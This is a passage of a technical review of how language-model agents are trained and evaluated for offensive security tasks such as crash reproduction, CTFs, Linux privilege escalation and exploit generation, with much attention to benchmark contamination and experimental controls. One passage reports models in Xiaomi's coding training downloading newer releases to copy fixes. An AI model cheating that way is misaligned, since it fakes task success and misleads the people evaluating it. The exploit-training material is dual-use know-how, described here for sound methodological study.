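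Overlap in projects is even harder to avoid. Ten projects supply 37.6% of CyberGym's tasks, or about 567, so training on those ten alone would give a model relevant experience for more than a third of the test.

### What is known about MiMo's data

*MiMo-V2.6* does not mention excluding CyberGym's tasks or projects from the OSS-Fuzz training data. Xiaomi's team may have done so without reporting it, so the amount of overlap is unknown. If the team excluded neither, the training and test sets very likely share some projects, but the number of shared vulnerabilities depends on which ones the team selected for training.

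A rough calculation limits how much of the gain could come from repeating test vulnerabilities during reinforcement learning. The 30 charted training steps used about 1,900 crash tasks. If the team drew them at random from 13,000 vulnerabilities, roughly the number OSS-Fuzz had found by 2025, about 220 would come from CyberGym, or 14% of the benchmark. Even if the model would otherwise have failed all of these and now solves every one, they would account for only about 14 points of the 54-point rise in its score. A larger pool would lower this limit. The calculation does not cover earlier training stages, which may have used the same vulnerabilities, or the benefit of practising on the same projects.

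Xiaomi has also released about 1,000 crash-reproduction tasks, which it used to train a smaller model with 9 billion parameters. Anyone can compare the tasks' identifiers and fixes with CyberGym's to determine whether the two sets overlap. The result would not apply to Pro and Flash unless the team confirmed that those models trained on the same tasks.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the training and test sets certainly overlap in the broader sense. The only security test reported for this model is a reduced version of MiMo Cyber Bench, one of Xiaomi's in-house test sets, which follow the same task distributions as the training sets. The test therefore shows little about performance on other kinds of task, even if no individual task appears in both sets.

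The same model's coding results suggest how much this can matter, because Xiaomi tested coding on both in-house and public benchmarks:

| Coding test | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | After Xiaomi's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Code Bench (mini), in-house | 19.5 | 59.9 | 40.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public | 32.0 | 47.6 | 15.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, public | 60.0 | 66.2 | 6.2 |

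The gain on the in-house test is more than twice the gain on either public test. Some of the difference may come from the lower starting score on the in-house test, which left more room for improvement. Still, a reader who saw only the in-house result would greatly overestimate the model's progress on outside tasks.

### How the other studies separated training from test

The CTF studies used different kinds of separation:

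| Study | How the training and test tasks differ | What they can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Different challenges | Years, recurring competitions and techniques |
| Muzsai and colleagues, own test | New puzzles from the same generator | Types of cryptographic weakness |
| Kong and colleagues | Different benchmarks | Practice platforms and known vulnerabilities |
| Bradway and colleagues, own test | Techniques excluded from training | The generator and its task format |

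Zhuo and colleagues removed challenges shared by the training and test sets, including three by hand, but did not separate the sets by date. Their training competitions span the whole period covered by NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Competitions often reuse themes, so removing a shared challenge can leave a similar one in the training set. For example, the training set has a challenge called babyheap from 0CTF 2017 and similarly named ones from 2018 and 2019. The paper lists its training challenges by competition and year, so other researchers could recalculate the gain after excluding any competition that supplied challenges to both sets.

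Kong and colleagues tested Pentest-R1 on benchmarks it had not trained on, but some of its training walkthroughs come from Hack The Box, whose competition also supplied challenges for Cybench. This is a weak reason for concern, because competition challenges and practice machines are usually different tasks. Overlap with AutoPenBench is a stronger concern, because its hardest tasks use known real-world vulnerabilities, and practice platforms often build machines around such vulnerabilities. A walkthrough may therefore already demonstrate an attack that the test requires.

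Bradway and colleagues made the strictest separation of the four by excluding whole techniques from training. The version that did best on those new techniques still gained nothing on InterCode-CTF, so a model can evidently learn habits that suit one generator without repeating any particular solution.

In the crash-reproduction studies, Feyospace-v1 and OpenAegis both learned from complete successful trajectories, the method most exposed to overlap. OpenAegis's training tasks partly share a source with CyberGym, and Feyospace's public vulnerability records may include some of the same bugs. Li and colleagues removed duplicates from those records, but that does not remove tasks that also appear in the test set. For both models, the informative check is to compare the training data with CyberGym by defect and by project, and to score the matching tasks separately.

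Li and colleagues attribute the fall in Feyospace-s0's repeat submissions to better analysis, but a model that had memorized answers or learned a project's file format during training would also need fewer submissions.

*Mastermind* uses CyberGym tasks to train its planner, so the training and test tasks have to be separated within that benchmark. CyberGym averages eight tasks per project, so a random split would leave most test tasks with at least one training task from the same project. Only a split by project would prevent this. The planner does not write the inputs, but it could still pass on what it has learned about a project's code.

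### Leakage through pretraining and the internet

A base model's pretraining data may already include information about a test vulnerability, such as bug reports, code changes that fix the bug, and write-ups of CTF challenges. Comparing a trained model with its own starting point partly controls for this, because both have the same pretraining. The control is incomplete because security training may make the model better at using facts memorized in pretraining. Xiaomi's comparison between generations lacks this control.

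An agent can also look up an answer during training or testing. Mei and colleagues have published 12,276 container images for ARVO, with an input that triggers each vulnerability. With open internet access, an agent could download the answers to most of CyberGym.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes similar behaviour in Xiaomi's coding tasks. Some models downloaded a newer release of the software they were supposed to repair and copied its fix. Xiaomi's team blocked network access, deleted later changes from the code's history and had another agent search for remaining leaks. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run. Crash-reproduction tests need similar restrictions.

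### Success before and after the knowledge cutoff

A model's pretraining data contain little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. If a model relies on remembered bugs, it should do worse on bugs disclosed after that date. Wang and colleagues compared results on bugs disclosed before and after the cutoff for four models. The first three columns of figures below come from their results, and the last gives an approximate 95% interval calculated from their counts.

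| Model | Before cutoff (%) | After cutoff (%) | Later tasks | Advantage before cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9 | 12.5 | 88 | −7.7 to 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 142 | 0.0 to 8.2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7 | 8.0 | 113 | −5.4 to 5.0 |
| o4-mini | 2.4 | 2.8 | 142 | −3.2 to 2.4 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had no strong effect. That conclusion is stronger than the intervals justify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are compatible with no effect, but also with an advantage of 6.5 points, more than half its score on the earlier tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 8 of the 142 later tasks, whereas its success rate on the earlier tasks would predict about 14.

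The later samples are too small to detect even a large effect reliably. Suppose memorization doubled a model's true success rate, from 5% on later tasks to 10% on earlier ones. With GPT-4.1's sample sizes, the difference would be statistically significant only about half the time. A null result therefore rules out very large effects but not moderate ones.

The two groups may also differ in ways unrelated to memory. Of GPT-4.1's 142 later tasks, 139 must be ones the team collected itself, while the earlier tasks come from ARVO. If the newer bugs were easier, they could hide an advantage from memorization, and if they were harder, the difference in difficulty could be mistaken for one. Testing a model whose training cutoff predates both groups would help separate difficulty from memory, because it could not have seen either group.

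Another result provides modest evidence against memorization. In CyberGym's hardest setting, the model receives the source code but no description of the bug, so remembering a report of it should be especially useful. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the target vulnerabilities overall and the same share (5 of 142) of those disclosed after its cutoff. Five successes are too few to rule out a moderate effect of memorization either.

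Wang and colleagues also argue that the answers require reasoning that isn't publicly available, and that low success rates confirm this. Success rates no longer support that argument, because some agents now score above 90%. The original cutoff test also can't rule out overlap for models with a cutoff after April 2025, because CyberGym has no later vulnerabilities to use for comparison. The dates of any security training data need checking too, because a model can learn about a bug during fine-tuning even if the bug was disclosed after the pretraining cutoff.

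### CyberGym-E2E and newer vulnerabilities

A test built from recent bugs would avoid much of this uncertainty. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark, but its 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects come from OSS-Fuzz, partly through ARVO and CyberGym. A model trained on CyberGym's bugs may therefore have trained on some of these as well.

In the end-to-end setting, an agent receives a project's source code without any description of a bug. It must find a vulnerability, write an input that triggers it and produce a patch. Any vulnerability counts as a success if the input crashes the original program, the patch stops that crash and the project's existing tests still pass. A separate check shows whether the patch also stops the crash from the original OSS-Fuzz input.

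Shi and colleagues ran their own cutoff test. With a $10 limit per task, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of earlier tasks and 18.8% of later ones. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies that the later group had only about 46 tasks, so the drop could be chance or a real effect.

These rates count any vulnerability that an agent finds and fixes, which makes them a weak measure of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.2% of the first 615 tasks, but its patch also stopped the original crash on only 7.6%. A model that remembered old bug reports would tend to find the original vulnerabilities, so comparing this stricter rate before and after the cutoff would be more informative.

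The benchmark's published scores are for general models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They do not include MiMo, Feyospace-v1 or OpenAegis, so they cannot show whether those models' gains carry over.

Shi and colleagues' construction method may be more useful for checking overlap than the current set of tasks. They can build environments directly from OSS-Fuzz reports, so they could add bugs disclosed after a given model finished training. However, the supply of new bugs is limited. CyberGym's 139 newest tasks came from almost nine months of reports, and a test with that many tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points for a model that solves half of them.

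### A procedure for checking overlap

The check starts with the training data, including any vulnerabilities used for fine-tuning or to train a teacher model. Each test task should then go through the following comparisons:

1. Match identifiers, allowing for the fact that one bug can have several in different databases.
2. Match the code changes that fixed the bugs, to find separate reports of the same defect.
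3. Match the error types and the functions active at the crash, and inspect close matches by hand.
4. Record whether the training data include the same fuzz harness or project.

Several methods are necessary because each misses some matches. Mei and colleagues found that 89.4% of the patches ARVO identifies do fix the corresponding vulnerability. If errors in two reports were independent, both patches would be correct only about 80% of the time, so comparing patches could miss about a fifth of the duplicates. Comparing crash reports is less reliable, since automatic matching missed about a third of the correct PoCs in Ding and Wu's audit.

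The next step is to group the test tasks by their closest match in the training data and report scores before and after training for each group. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Closest match in the training data | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same vulnerability or defect | 100 | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Same fuzz harness | 200 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| Same project only | 300 | 30 | 55 | 25 |
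| No shared project | 400 | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 29.0 | 55.5 | 26.5 |

The overall gain would be 26.5 points. Removing the 100 tasks with a shared defect lowers it only to 22.8, but the gain on unfamiliar projects is 15 points, well above its margin of error of about 6. This 15-point gain is the figure to use for a claim about new software. If the developers published only the overall gain, readers could not tell this model from one that gained 26.5 points in every group.

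The groups may differ in more than overlap. Projects with many reported bugs might, for example, have simpler file formats and so be easier to learn. Developers can deal with this before training by choosing some projects at random and keeping all their vulnerabilities out of the training data. The excluded projects should then be about as difficult, on average, as the included ones.

A split by date also addresses overlap with pretraining data, provided that the test bugs became public after both the model's knowledge cutoff and the collection of its security training data. Each bug should be dated by its first public trace, which may be a code change made before formal disclosure. A date split still leaves the same projects in both the training and test sets, and a new report can concern an old defect. Mei and colleagues found more than 300 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had wrongly recorded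 as fixed and that were still unpatched. The cleanest test therefore uses recent bugs from projects that the model's developers excluded from training.

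## Separating the effect of the execution reward from imitation

The execution reward may contribute little to a higher score, even on vulnerabilities that share nothing with the training data. Most developers first train the model to imitate a stronger model's trajectories, then use reinforcement learning (RL) on its own attempts. Papers usually report the final model's gain over the base model, which includes the effects of both stages. Imitation alone can give the model tool commands, working habits and knowledge of vulnerabilities.

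If the developers also filtered the imitation data by execution, a single before-and-after score separates neither the filter nor the reward from plain imitation.

### Control runs

Developers could separate these effects by training a few extra models:

| Control run | Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | Final model | Everything the RL stage added |
| Fine-tuning on unfiltered trajectories | Fine-tuning on successful ones | The success filter |
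| More imitation, with as much compute as the RL stage used | Final model | The reward's advantage over further imitation |
| RL without imitation | Base model and final model | How far the reward depends on imitation |

The fine-tuned model is the easiest control to obtain, because developers already have that checkpoint when RL begins. But RL also adds compute and practice with the tools, so the difference between the model before and after RL is not due to the reward alone.

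The unfiltered control needs the same number of trajectories on the same tasks. A success filter also shifts the training set towards easier tasks, as in CTF-Dojo, and this shift could itself help or harm the model.

An equal-compute comparison has to count the compute used to generate attempts. For Xiaomi's full-size Pro model, generating attempts took 43.8% of the RL compute budget, slightly more than the training updates. An imitation run with the same budget could train for longer on its existing trajectories or use a teacher to generate new ones. Developers should try both, since repeating old trajectories may soon stop helping.

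### The 9-billion-parameter model distilled from MiMo

*MiMo-V2.6* reports scores after each training stage for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Xiaomi's team fine-tuned it on data generated by MiMo, then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 crash-reproduction tasks. On a reduced version of MiMo Cyber Bench, avg@3 rose from 5.7% to 31.3% after fine-tuning and to 47.0% after GRPO. GRPO therefore added 15.7 points, or 38% of the total gain of 41.3 points.

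Comparing the two stages by points gained slightly favours distillation, because it came first and had more failures to remove. Distillation eliminated 27% of the base model's failures, and RL eliminated 23% of those that remained, so by this measure the two stages contributed about equally.

The 15.7-point gain also depends on the distillation. If the base model had a 5.7% chance of success on every task, 39% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success and so provide no training signal. At the 31.3% rate after distillation, fewer than 1% of groups would contain no success. Real success rates vary between tasks, but applying the same RL directly to the base model would probably have provided much less training signal.

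Some of the distillation gain may come from execution rewards, because the full-size MiMo models had trained on crash reproduction with such rewards. Distilling from a MiMo checkpoint saved before RL would show how much of the reward's effect passed to the small model through imitation.

Another part of the gain may come from familiarity with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B scored between 36.4% and 60.6% depending on which of seven scaffolds it used. After distillation the range narrowed to 58.5–65.3%, and the score rose most in the scaffold where the base model had done worst. The base model's 5.7% on crash reproduction may likewise understate its knowledge of vulnerabilities.

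The split also varies widely between tests. The table gives the points each stage added. Xiaomi's team ran RL separately for each domain, starting each time from the same distilled model.

| Test | Added by distillation | Added by RL | RL's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 25.6 | 15.7 | 38% |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 32.1 | 8.3 | 21% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.6 | 3.0 | 19% |
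| SWE-bench Verified | 1.1 | 5.1 | 82% |
| AutomationBench | 25.3 | 2.8 | 10% |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 61% |

The 38% figure cannot be applied to the full MiMo models or to another group's results, because the shares ranged from 10% to 82% even for a single small model.

The in-house cybersecurity test follows the training distribution and probably uses the same success rule as the RL reward, so RL trained the model to meet the standard it was then tested on. CyberGym scores for the distilled and final models would show how much of the 15.7 points remains under a different rule. The experiment used only about 1,000 training tasks, so it provides little evidence about what RL would add at a larger scale.

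Xiaomi has released the distilled model, the RL software and the tasks, so outside groups could run the missing controls, starting with further fine-tuning at equal compute.

### Privilege escalation by stage

*Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) also reports each stage separately. Its agent starts with an ordinary user account on a Linux machine and has to gain root access. Each machine has a known type of configuration weakness, such as a password left in a file, so the agent exploits misconfigurations rather than discovering bugs in code. Every test machine is exploitable, so the agent never has to recognize that a machine is secure.

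The researchers trained PrivEsc-LLM by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on a teacher's successful trajectories and then applying RLVR. Ten generators produced the training machines. The test has 12 fixed scenarios with ten runs each, or 120 runs per model. The researchers kept the test's specific passwords, file names and solution paths out of training, but ten of the 12 scenarios belong to families of weakness that the generators cover, so those ten differ from the training machines mainly in their details.

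The March 2026 version of the study and a later revision use different teachers, trajectories and rewards. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached root within 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model.

| Version | Base model | After fine-tuning | After RL | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 42.5 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 97.5 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Revision | 40.8 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 100.0 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

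RL contributed 15.0 points of the 53.3-point gain in March and 14.1 of 52.5 in the revision, a little over a quarter each time. In the revision, 25 runs still failed after fine-tuning, and RL eliminated 17 of those failures. Both RL gains exceed the margin of error of about 8 points for 120 runs. However, repeated runs on 12 scenarios are weak evidence of how the models would do on other scenarios.

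A further 240 runs per model and prompt indicate how stable the split is. The final model led the fine-tuned one by 9.2 points with the standard prompt, and by 15.4 and 12.5 points with two other prompts. The base model was far more sensitive to the prompt, scoring 42.1% with the standard one and 21.7% with the shortest. A developer who tested with the shortest prompt would report a much larger total gain, mostly because the base model's score was lower.

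Giving the fine-tuned model more rounds did not make up for the missing RL stage. In the March results, raising the limit from 20 to 60 rounds lifted its score only from 80.8% to 81.7% and left PrivEsc-LLM at 95.8%. Shorter limits favour PrivEsc-LLM, which already reached 95% at 10 rounds, against 38% for the base model.

In the revision, PrivEsc-LLM beat Claude Opus 4.7 at 5 rounds (78.3% to 66.7%) but trailed it at 20 rounds. The lead at 5 rounds is partly due to differences in what the models were trained to do, since PrivEsc-LLM's reward favoured fast, efficient success. A round can also contain several commands, and in one recorded success PrivEsc-LLM issued nine in its first round. Normann and colleagues estimate that a successful run costs about $0.002 with PrivEsc-LLM and $0.18 with Claude, an 83-fold difference.

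The March results for each scenario suggest that RL partly repaired damage from imitation. In a scenario with a reused password, the base model succeeded in all ten runs, the fine-tuned model in six, and the final model in all ten. In another scenario, the three models succeeded in ten, nine and ten runs, respectively. These two scenarios account for five of the 17 net successes that RL added within 60 rounds.

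The researchers write that the largest gains over fine-tuning appear where reliable multi-step exploitation matters most. But the two largest gains, each four more successful runs out of ten, came in the reused-password scenario and one with a weak root password. With so few runs per scenario, such differences are too noisy to show which skills improved.

### The reward compared with better imitation

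Besides root access, the March reward gave credit for speed and varied early inspection, and it penalized repeated commands and failed tool calls. Any of these additional terms could have produced some of the gain.

For the revision, Normann and colleagues compared four rewards on newly generated machines from the training families. The fine-tuned model solved about 76% of them. Training with a reward based mainly on the outcome raised this to a peak of about 88%, and versions that added terms for rounds, cost or both peaked between 87% and 90%. The differences among the four rewards are well within the margin of error for 100 runs per version. Checking for root access therefore seems to account for most of the improvement on this test.

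The peak scores somewhat overstate the gain from RL because each is the best of several checkpoints. By the end of training, the outcome-based version had fallen to 83%. The version that also rewarded fewer rounds had fallen to 75%, about where it started, so its last checkpoint alone would show almost no gain from RL.

Better imitation data made an even larger difference. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on six sets of 2,000 trajectories that differed in whether the teacher received the solution and how much of its reasoning the student saw. Success on the generated machines ranged from 51.4%, when the teacher had the solutions and the student saw no reasoning, to 73.2%, when the teacher had no solutions and the student saw all the reasoning. This 21.8-point difference exceeds the 11 to 14 points that RL added at its peak. A developer who starts from poor trajectories could therefore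 credit the reward with improvements that better trajectories would also have brought.

These experiments are also relevant to the hints that Zhuo and colleagues gave their teachers in CTF-Dojo. Students whose teacher had no solutions scored 8 points higher than students whose teacher had them when the trajectories included full reasoning, but 2 points lower when the reasoning was shortened. The teacher with solutions also ran with its thinking mode off, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hints, but it gives some reason to suspect that students learn less from successes obtained with hints.

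RL used more compute than fine-tuning. In the revision, fine-tuning took 1 hour and 40 minutes on four graphics processors, while RL took about 11.5 hours to reach the chosen checkpoint, nearly seven times as long. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 119 of the 120 test runs, so the student still had more to learn from it. The chosen fine-tuned checkpoint was the last of ten passes through the data, so more imitation might have helped. An imitation run with another 11.5 hours and fresh trajectories would be the fairest comparison for the final 14 points.

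Transfer to an unfamiliar weakness was inconsistent. The researchers excluded from training the whole family of weaknesses involving access to Docker, a system for running containers. In March, the base model succeeded in two of ten runs on this scenario, the fine-tuned model in six and the final model in nine, which the researchers interpreted as transfer of knowledge from pretraining. In the revision, the final model succeeded in only two. It identified the Docker access immediately but usually could not complete the escape.

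A difference of nine to two is unlikely to come from chance in the test runs alone, so something in the revised training or in that training run must have mattered. On the other 11 scenarios, the revised model succeeded in all 110 runs. This is strong evidence that the training works on familiar kinds of weakness, but it does not support a claim about new kinds.

### Trajectories that nobody executed

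*Cyber-Zero* (2025) removes execution from the training data. It uses language models to simulate complete CTF attempts, including the environment's replies, and fine-tunes other models on the results. It reports that its best 32-billion-parameter model performs about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3-0324, which was one of the teacher models in CTF-Dojo.

The study's conclusion gives a gain of up to 11.4 points, but a figure of 13.1 is also quoted. The two baselines that Zhuo and colleagues give for Qwen3-32B probably explain the discrepancy, because they produce exactly these gains:

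| | CTF-Dojo | Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| Training trajectories | 486 | 9,464 |
| Source of the command outputs | Real containers | Simulation |
| Average score after training (%) | 31.9 | 33.4 |
| Gain over a baseline of 22.0% | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Gain over a baseline of 20.3% | 11.6 | 13.1 |

The real difference between Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo is 1.5 points, or about five of the 323 challenges, which is well within the margin of error. Comparing Cyber-Zero's 13.1 points with CTF-Dojo's 9.9 would mix the baselines and more than double that difference. The matching baselines also suggest that both studies used the same scaffold and test settings, so the scaffold is unlikely to hide a large difference between them.

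Execution is evidently not necessary for a gain of about ten points on these tests. It may still make each trajectory more valuable, since CTF-Dojo achieved a similar result with about a twentieth as many trajectories as Cyber-Zero's 9,464. But the later trajectories in a large set often add less than the early ones, so Cyber-Zero might have reached nearly the same score with far fewer. The two sets also differ in their challenges and in how a model produced the solutions.

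A fairer test would fine-tune the same model on 486 trajectories from each set, matched by challenge type and length. To isolate the effect of execution, researchers could have one teacher attempt the CTF-Dojo challenges both in real containers and in simulation, then train a separate student on each set of attempts. Adding a set of failed attempts from the real containers would separate the effect of real command outputs from that of filtering for success.

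### Fine-tuning judged without execution

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, used neither RL nor execution. Their model receives public information about a known vulnerability, including its entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, and writes a demonstration exploit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on public exploits for about 4,500 vulnerabilities, after a stronger model had rewritten the exploits and added reasoning. GPT-5.2 then scored each output out of 26 by comparing it with a reference exploit.

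On 46 vulnerabilities that allow remote code execution, the average score rose from 6.58 to 9.38, the 42.5% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. On 22 path traversal vulnerabilities, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, the average score fell from 13.53 to 10.18. Weighting the two groups by size gives a rise from about 8.8 to 9.6, or 9%. This figure is approximate because the averages leave out rejected outputs, and the two models may have had different outputs rejected.

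The largest part of the improvement on remote code execution, 0.87 points, came from the criterion for avoiding destructive side effects. Targeting accuracy, which measures whether the exploit addresses the right flaw in the right way, rose by only 0.26 on a five-point scale. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model what a careful exploit looks like more than how to write one that works.

Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal relies more on memorizing simple patterns, while remote code execution benefits from learned reasoning. The scores cannot confirm this, because an exploit's neatness does not determine whether it works when run. The researchers recommend execution as the main measure of correctness in future work, with a language model judging secondary qualities, and they propose RLVR as a next step. Before that, running both models' existing outputs against the 68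 vulnerable programs would show whether imitation had produced any more working exploits.

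## Comparing trained models with scaffolding alone

Developers can also raise a model's score without training it, by giving it better tools, clearer instructions, a planning step or a record of its earlier failures. These changes usually cost much less than training and also work with models whose weights are not public. A gain from training is therefore most valuable if it persists when the base model also has a good scaffold.

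### A two-by-two comparison

The fair test runs the base and the trained model in both a plain and an improved scaffold, on the same tasks. Here is an example with invented numbers of solved tasks out of 100:

| | Plain scaffold | Improved scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Trained model | 48 | 56 | 8 |
| Gain from training | 18 | 6 | |

Training alone fixes 18 of the base model's failures, and the scaffold alone fixes 20. Twelve tasks are in both groups, perhaps because the base model fails them by submitting untested inputs, which either change would correct. The two changes together therefore fix 26 failures, not 38. Comparing only the base model's score of 30 with the combined score of 56 could make all 26 points look like the effect of training, although training adds only six to what the scaffold achieves alone.

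Training the model and improving the scaffold together can also produce a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. This could happen if the improved scaffold included a debugger that only the trained model used well.

All four runs need the same token budget and the same rule for counting a success. If the improved scaffold uses three times as many tokens per attempt, the plain one should get three attempts for each attempt by the improved one.

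### A trained planner for models that stay fixed

*Mastermind* combines training with scaffolding in a system for CyberGym. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a planner. It writes a strategy of up to 2,000 tokens on where to look in the source code, what kind of input to build and how to check it, but never runs a command. A separate executor model, whose weights stay fixed, carries out the strategy. The executors were GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and GLM 5.1 in Claude Code.

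The system also records the strategy and outcome of each attempt, and the planner reads these records before the next attempt at the same task. The system makes up to eight attempts of 15 minutes each and stops when an input passes the differential test.

The planner was first trained by supervised fine-tuning on recorded Claude Code and Codex sessions, where it learned to predict the next strategy from the session so far. It was then trained with GRPO. For each task, it wrote 16 strategies in two groups of eight. Each strategy in a group started from a different assumption, such as an error in reading a file format. GPT-5.4 mini carried out the strategies.

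The reward depends on how far each attempt gets, from no progress to full reproduction. Full reproduction earns 12 raw points, and a wrong crash, meaning one that fails the differential test, earns 8. But training uses a logarithm of these points, so a wrong crash still earns about 86% of the main reward for full reproduction. Even so, the planner does not seem to have learned to stop at wrong crashes. Across the three executors, 35 tasks ended in one with the trained planner, compared with 62 with an untrained planner.

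The researchers trained the planner on 260 tasks and tested on 200 others. They split the benchmark by task, not by project, so the planner may have trained on other bugs in the software used for testing. The table gives the percentage of the 200 test tasks solved.

| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | GLM 5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent attempts (best-of-8) | 42.5 | 54.5 | 63.0 |
| Best-of-8 with hints from static analysis | 43.0 | 61.0 | 70.5 |
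| Iterative improvement, without a separate planner | 53.0 | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Untrained planner with stored experience | 45.0 | 58.5 | 72.5 |
| Trained planner with stored experience | 60.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |

These percentages match the task counts in the paper, such as 169 of 200 for the 84.5%. However, the abstract compares only GPT-5.5's score with best-of-8 and iterative improvement. It compares the other two models' scores with those of an untrained planner, which gives gains of 15.0 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 12.5 for GLM 5.1.

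The untrained planner is a weak baseline because it does worse than having no planner. Iterative improvement, in which the system summarizes each failed attempt for the next one, beats it by 4.5 to 8.5 points. Over iterative improvement, the trained planner adds 7.0 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 4.0 for GLM 5.1 and 7.5 for GPT-5.5. If the scores are treated as separate samples, each gain is within its margin of error of about 8 to 10 points. All three gains are positive, which is some support for a real effect, but they share the same test tasks and planner. Results for each task would allow a more precise comparison.

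### The planner's share and the share of stored experience

The researchers ran all four combinations of planner and stored experience only for GPT-5.4 mini (scores in percent):

| | Without stored experience | With stored experience |
|---|---|---|
| No trained planner | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Trained planner | 45.5 | 60.0 |

The planner alone adds 3.0 points and the experience alone adds 10.5. Together they add 17.5, which is 4.0 more than the sum, but with 200 tasks the excess could easily be due to chance. For the other two executors, moving from best-of-8 to iterative improvement adds 12.5 and 14.0 points, and the trained planner then adds 4.0 and 7.5. Stored experience, which requires no training, therefore accounts for more of the improvement over best-of-8 than the trained planner does.

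The trained planner matters much more on the first attempt, when the system has no experience of the task. It raises GPT-5.4 mini's first-attempt score from 22.0% to 35.0% and GPT-5.5's from 23.5% to 47.0%. Having a plan does not by itself explain these gains, because in a separate test GPT-5.4 mini scored 24.0% with a strategy from an untrained planner and 23.5% with none. The trained planner's 13-point gain with GPT-5.4 mini shrinks to 3 points when the system can make eight attempts without stored experience, probably because repeated sampling finds many of the same solutions.

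The paper attributes the trained planner's improvement over the untrained one to GRPO, but the trained planner had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement includes the effect of imitation. Testing the planner after fine-tuning alone would show how much the execution-based reward added.

Some of the paper's other comparisons involve unequal budgets. It compares the full system's 84.5% with 60.0% for GPT-5.5 in an "open-book" setting that supplies the crash report and the developers' patch. The full system had up to eight attempts per task, while GPT-5.5 had one. With one attempt each, the open-book setting scores higher, 60.0% to 47.0%.

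The paper also reports that the full system used 560 executor runs, iterative improvement used 753 and best-of-8 used 1,600. Best-of-8 continued after a success, whereas the other two methods stopped. If it had stopped too, it would have needed about 850 to 1,090 runs, based on its success rates after one, two and eight attempts. The full system would still use the fewest runs at test time, but one pass through the training tasks takes 4,160 runs with GPT-5.4 mini, which cost about $1,400 at the paper's approximate prices.

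The 15-minute limit favours the full system because it applies to the executor, so the planner can do part of the analysis without using up that time. Half of GLM 5.1's best-of-8 attempts lasted nearly the full 15 minutes, and with a longer limit the executor might need the planner less. The system also receives the result of the differential test after each attempt. This limits its use, because someone looking for a new vulnerability could not run that test.

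### Scaffold gains without training

The security company depthfirst reported a larger gain on CyberGym without training any model. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* gives approximate success rates for each stage of development:

| Change | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the starting scaffold | 22 |
| GPT-5 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 |
| An explanation of how the fuzz harness tests an input | 38 |
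| Tools for editing and recompiling the program | 41 |
| A separate agent that traces data and adds debugging output | 48 |
| Helper agents for small tasks | 51 |
| Finished system | 53 |

The company's headline figure, a 90% improvement, comes from comparing 53% with the roughly 28% that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 8 of the 25 points may come from the change of base model, since the two models differed by that much in the starting scaffold. The scaffold changes then raised GPT-5's score by about 23 points, slightly more than fine-tuning added to Feyospace-s2.

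This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the individual steps are uncertain because the company developed the system on 50 tasks, where an 8-point increase is only four tasks. The final test used about 1,320 other tasks, all from the part of CyberGym that comes from ARVO. The post gives no token budget, and the agent could test up to 50 inputs at once. depthfirst warns that the result is not directly comparable with those of more general agents, because it designed the system for CyberGym.

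The intermediate stages show why gains from training and scaffolding may overlap. When the agent was first able to recompile the program, it often submitted guesses instead. Performance improved more once a separate agent added debugging output. OpenAegis learned a related habit through fine-tuning, compiling programs with a sanitizer far more often than its starting model did. A separate debugging agent might therefore help the trained OpenAegis less than it helped GPT-5.

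depthfirst argues that better models and better scaffolds are additive. In support, it points out that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 50% on CyberGym soon after its own evaluation. That result shows that a better model can raise the score about as much as a better scaffold, but only running Claude Opus 4.5 in depthfirst's scaffold would show whether the two gains add.

### One model in several scaffolds

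*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own scaffold, Cve2PoC, with existing ones, running the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in each. For each of 617 known vulnerabilities in JavaScript, Python and Go software, the model receives a public description and writes a program to demonstrate the vulnerability.

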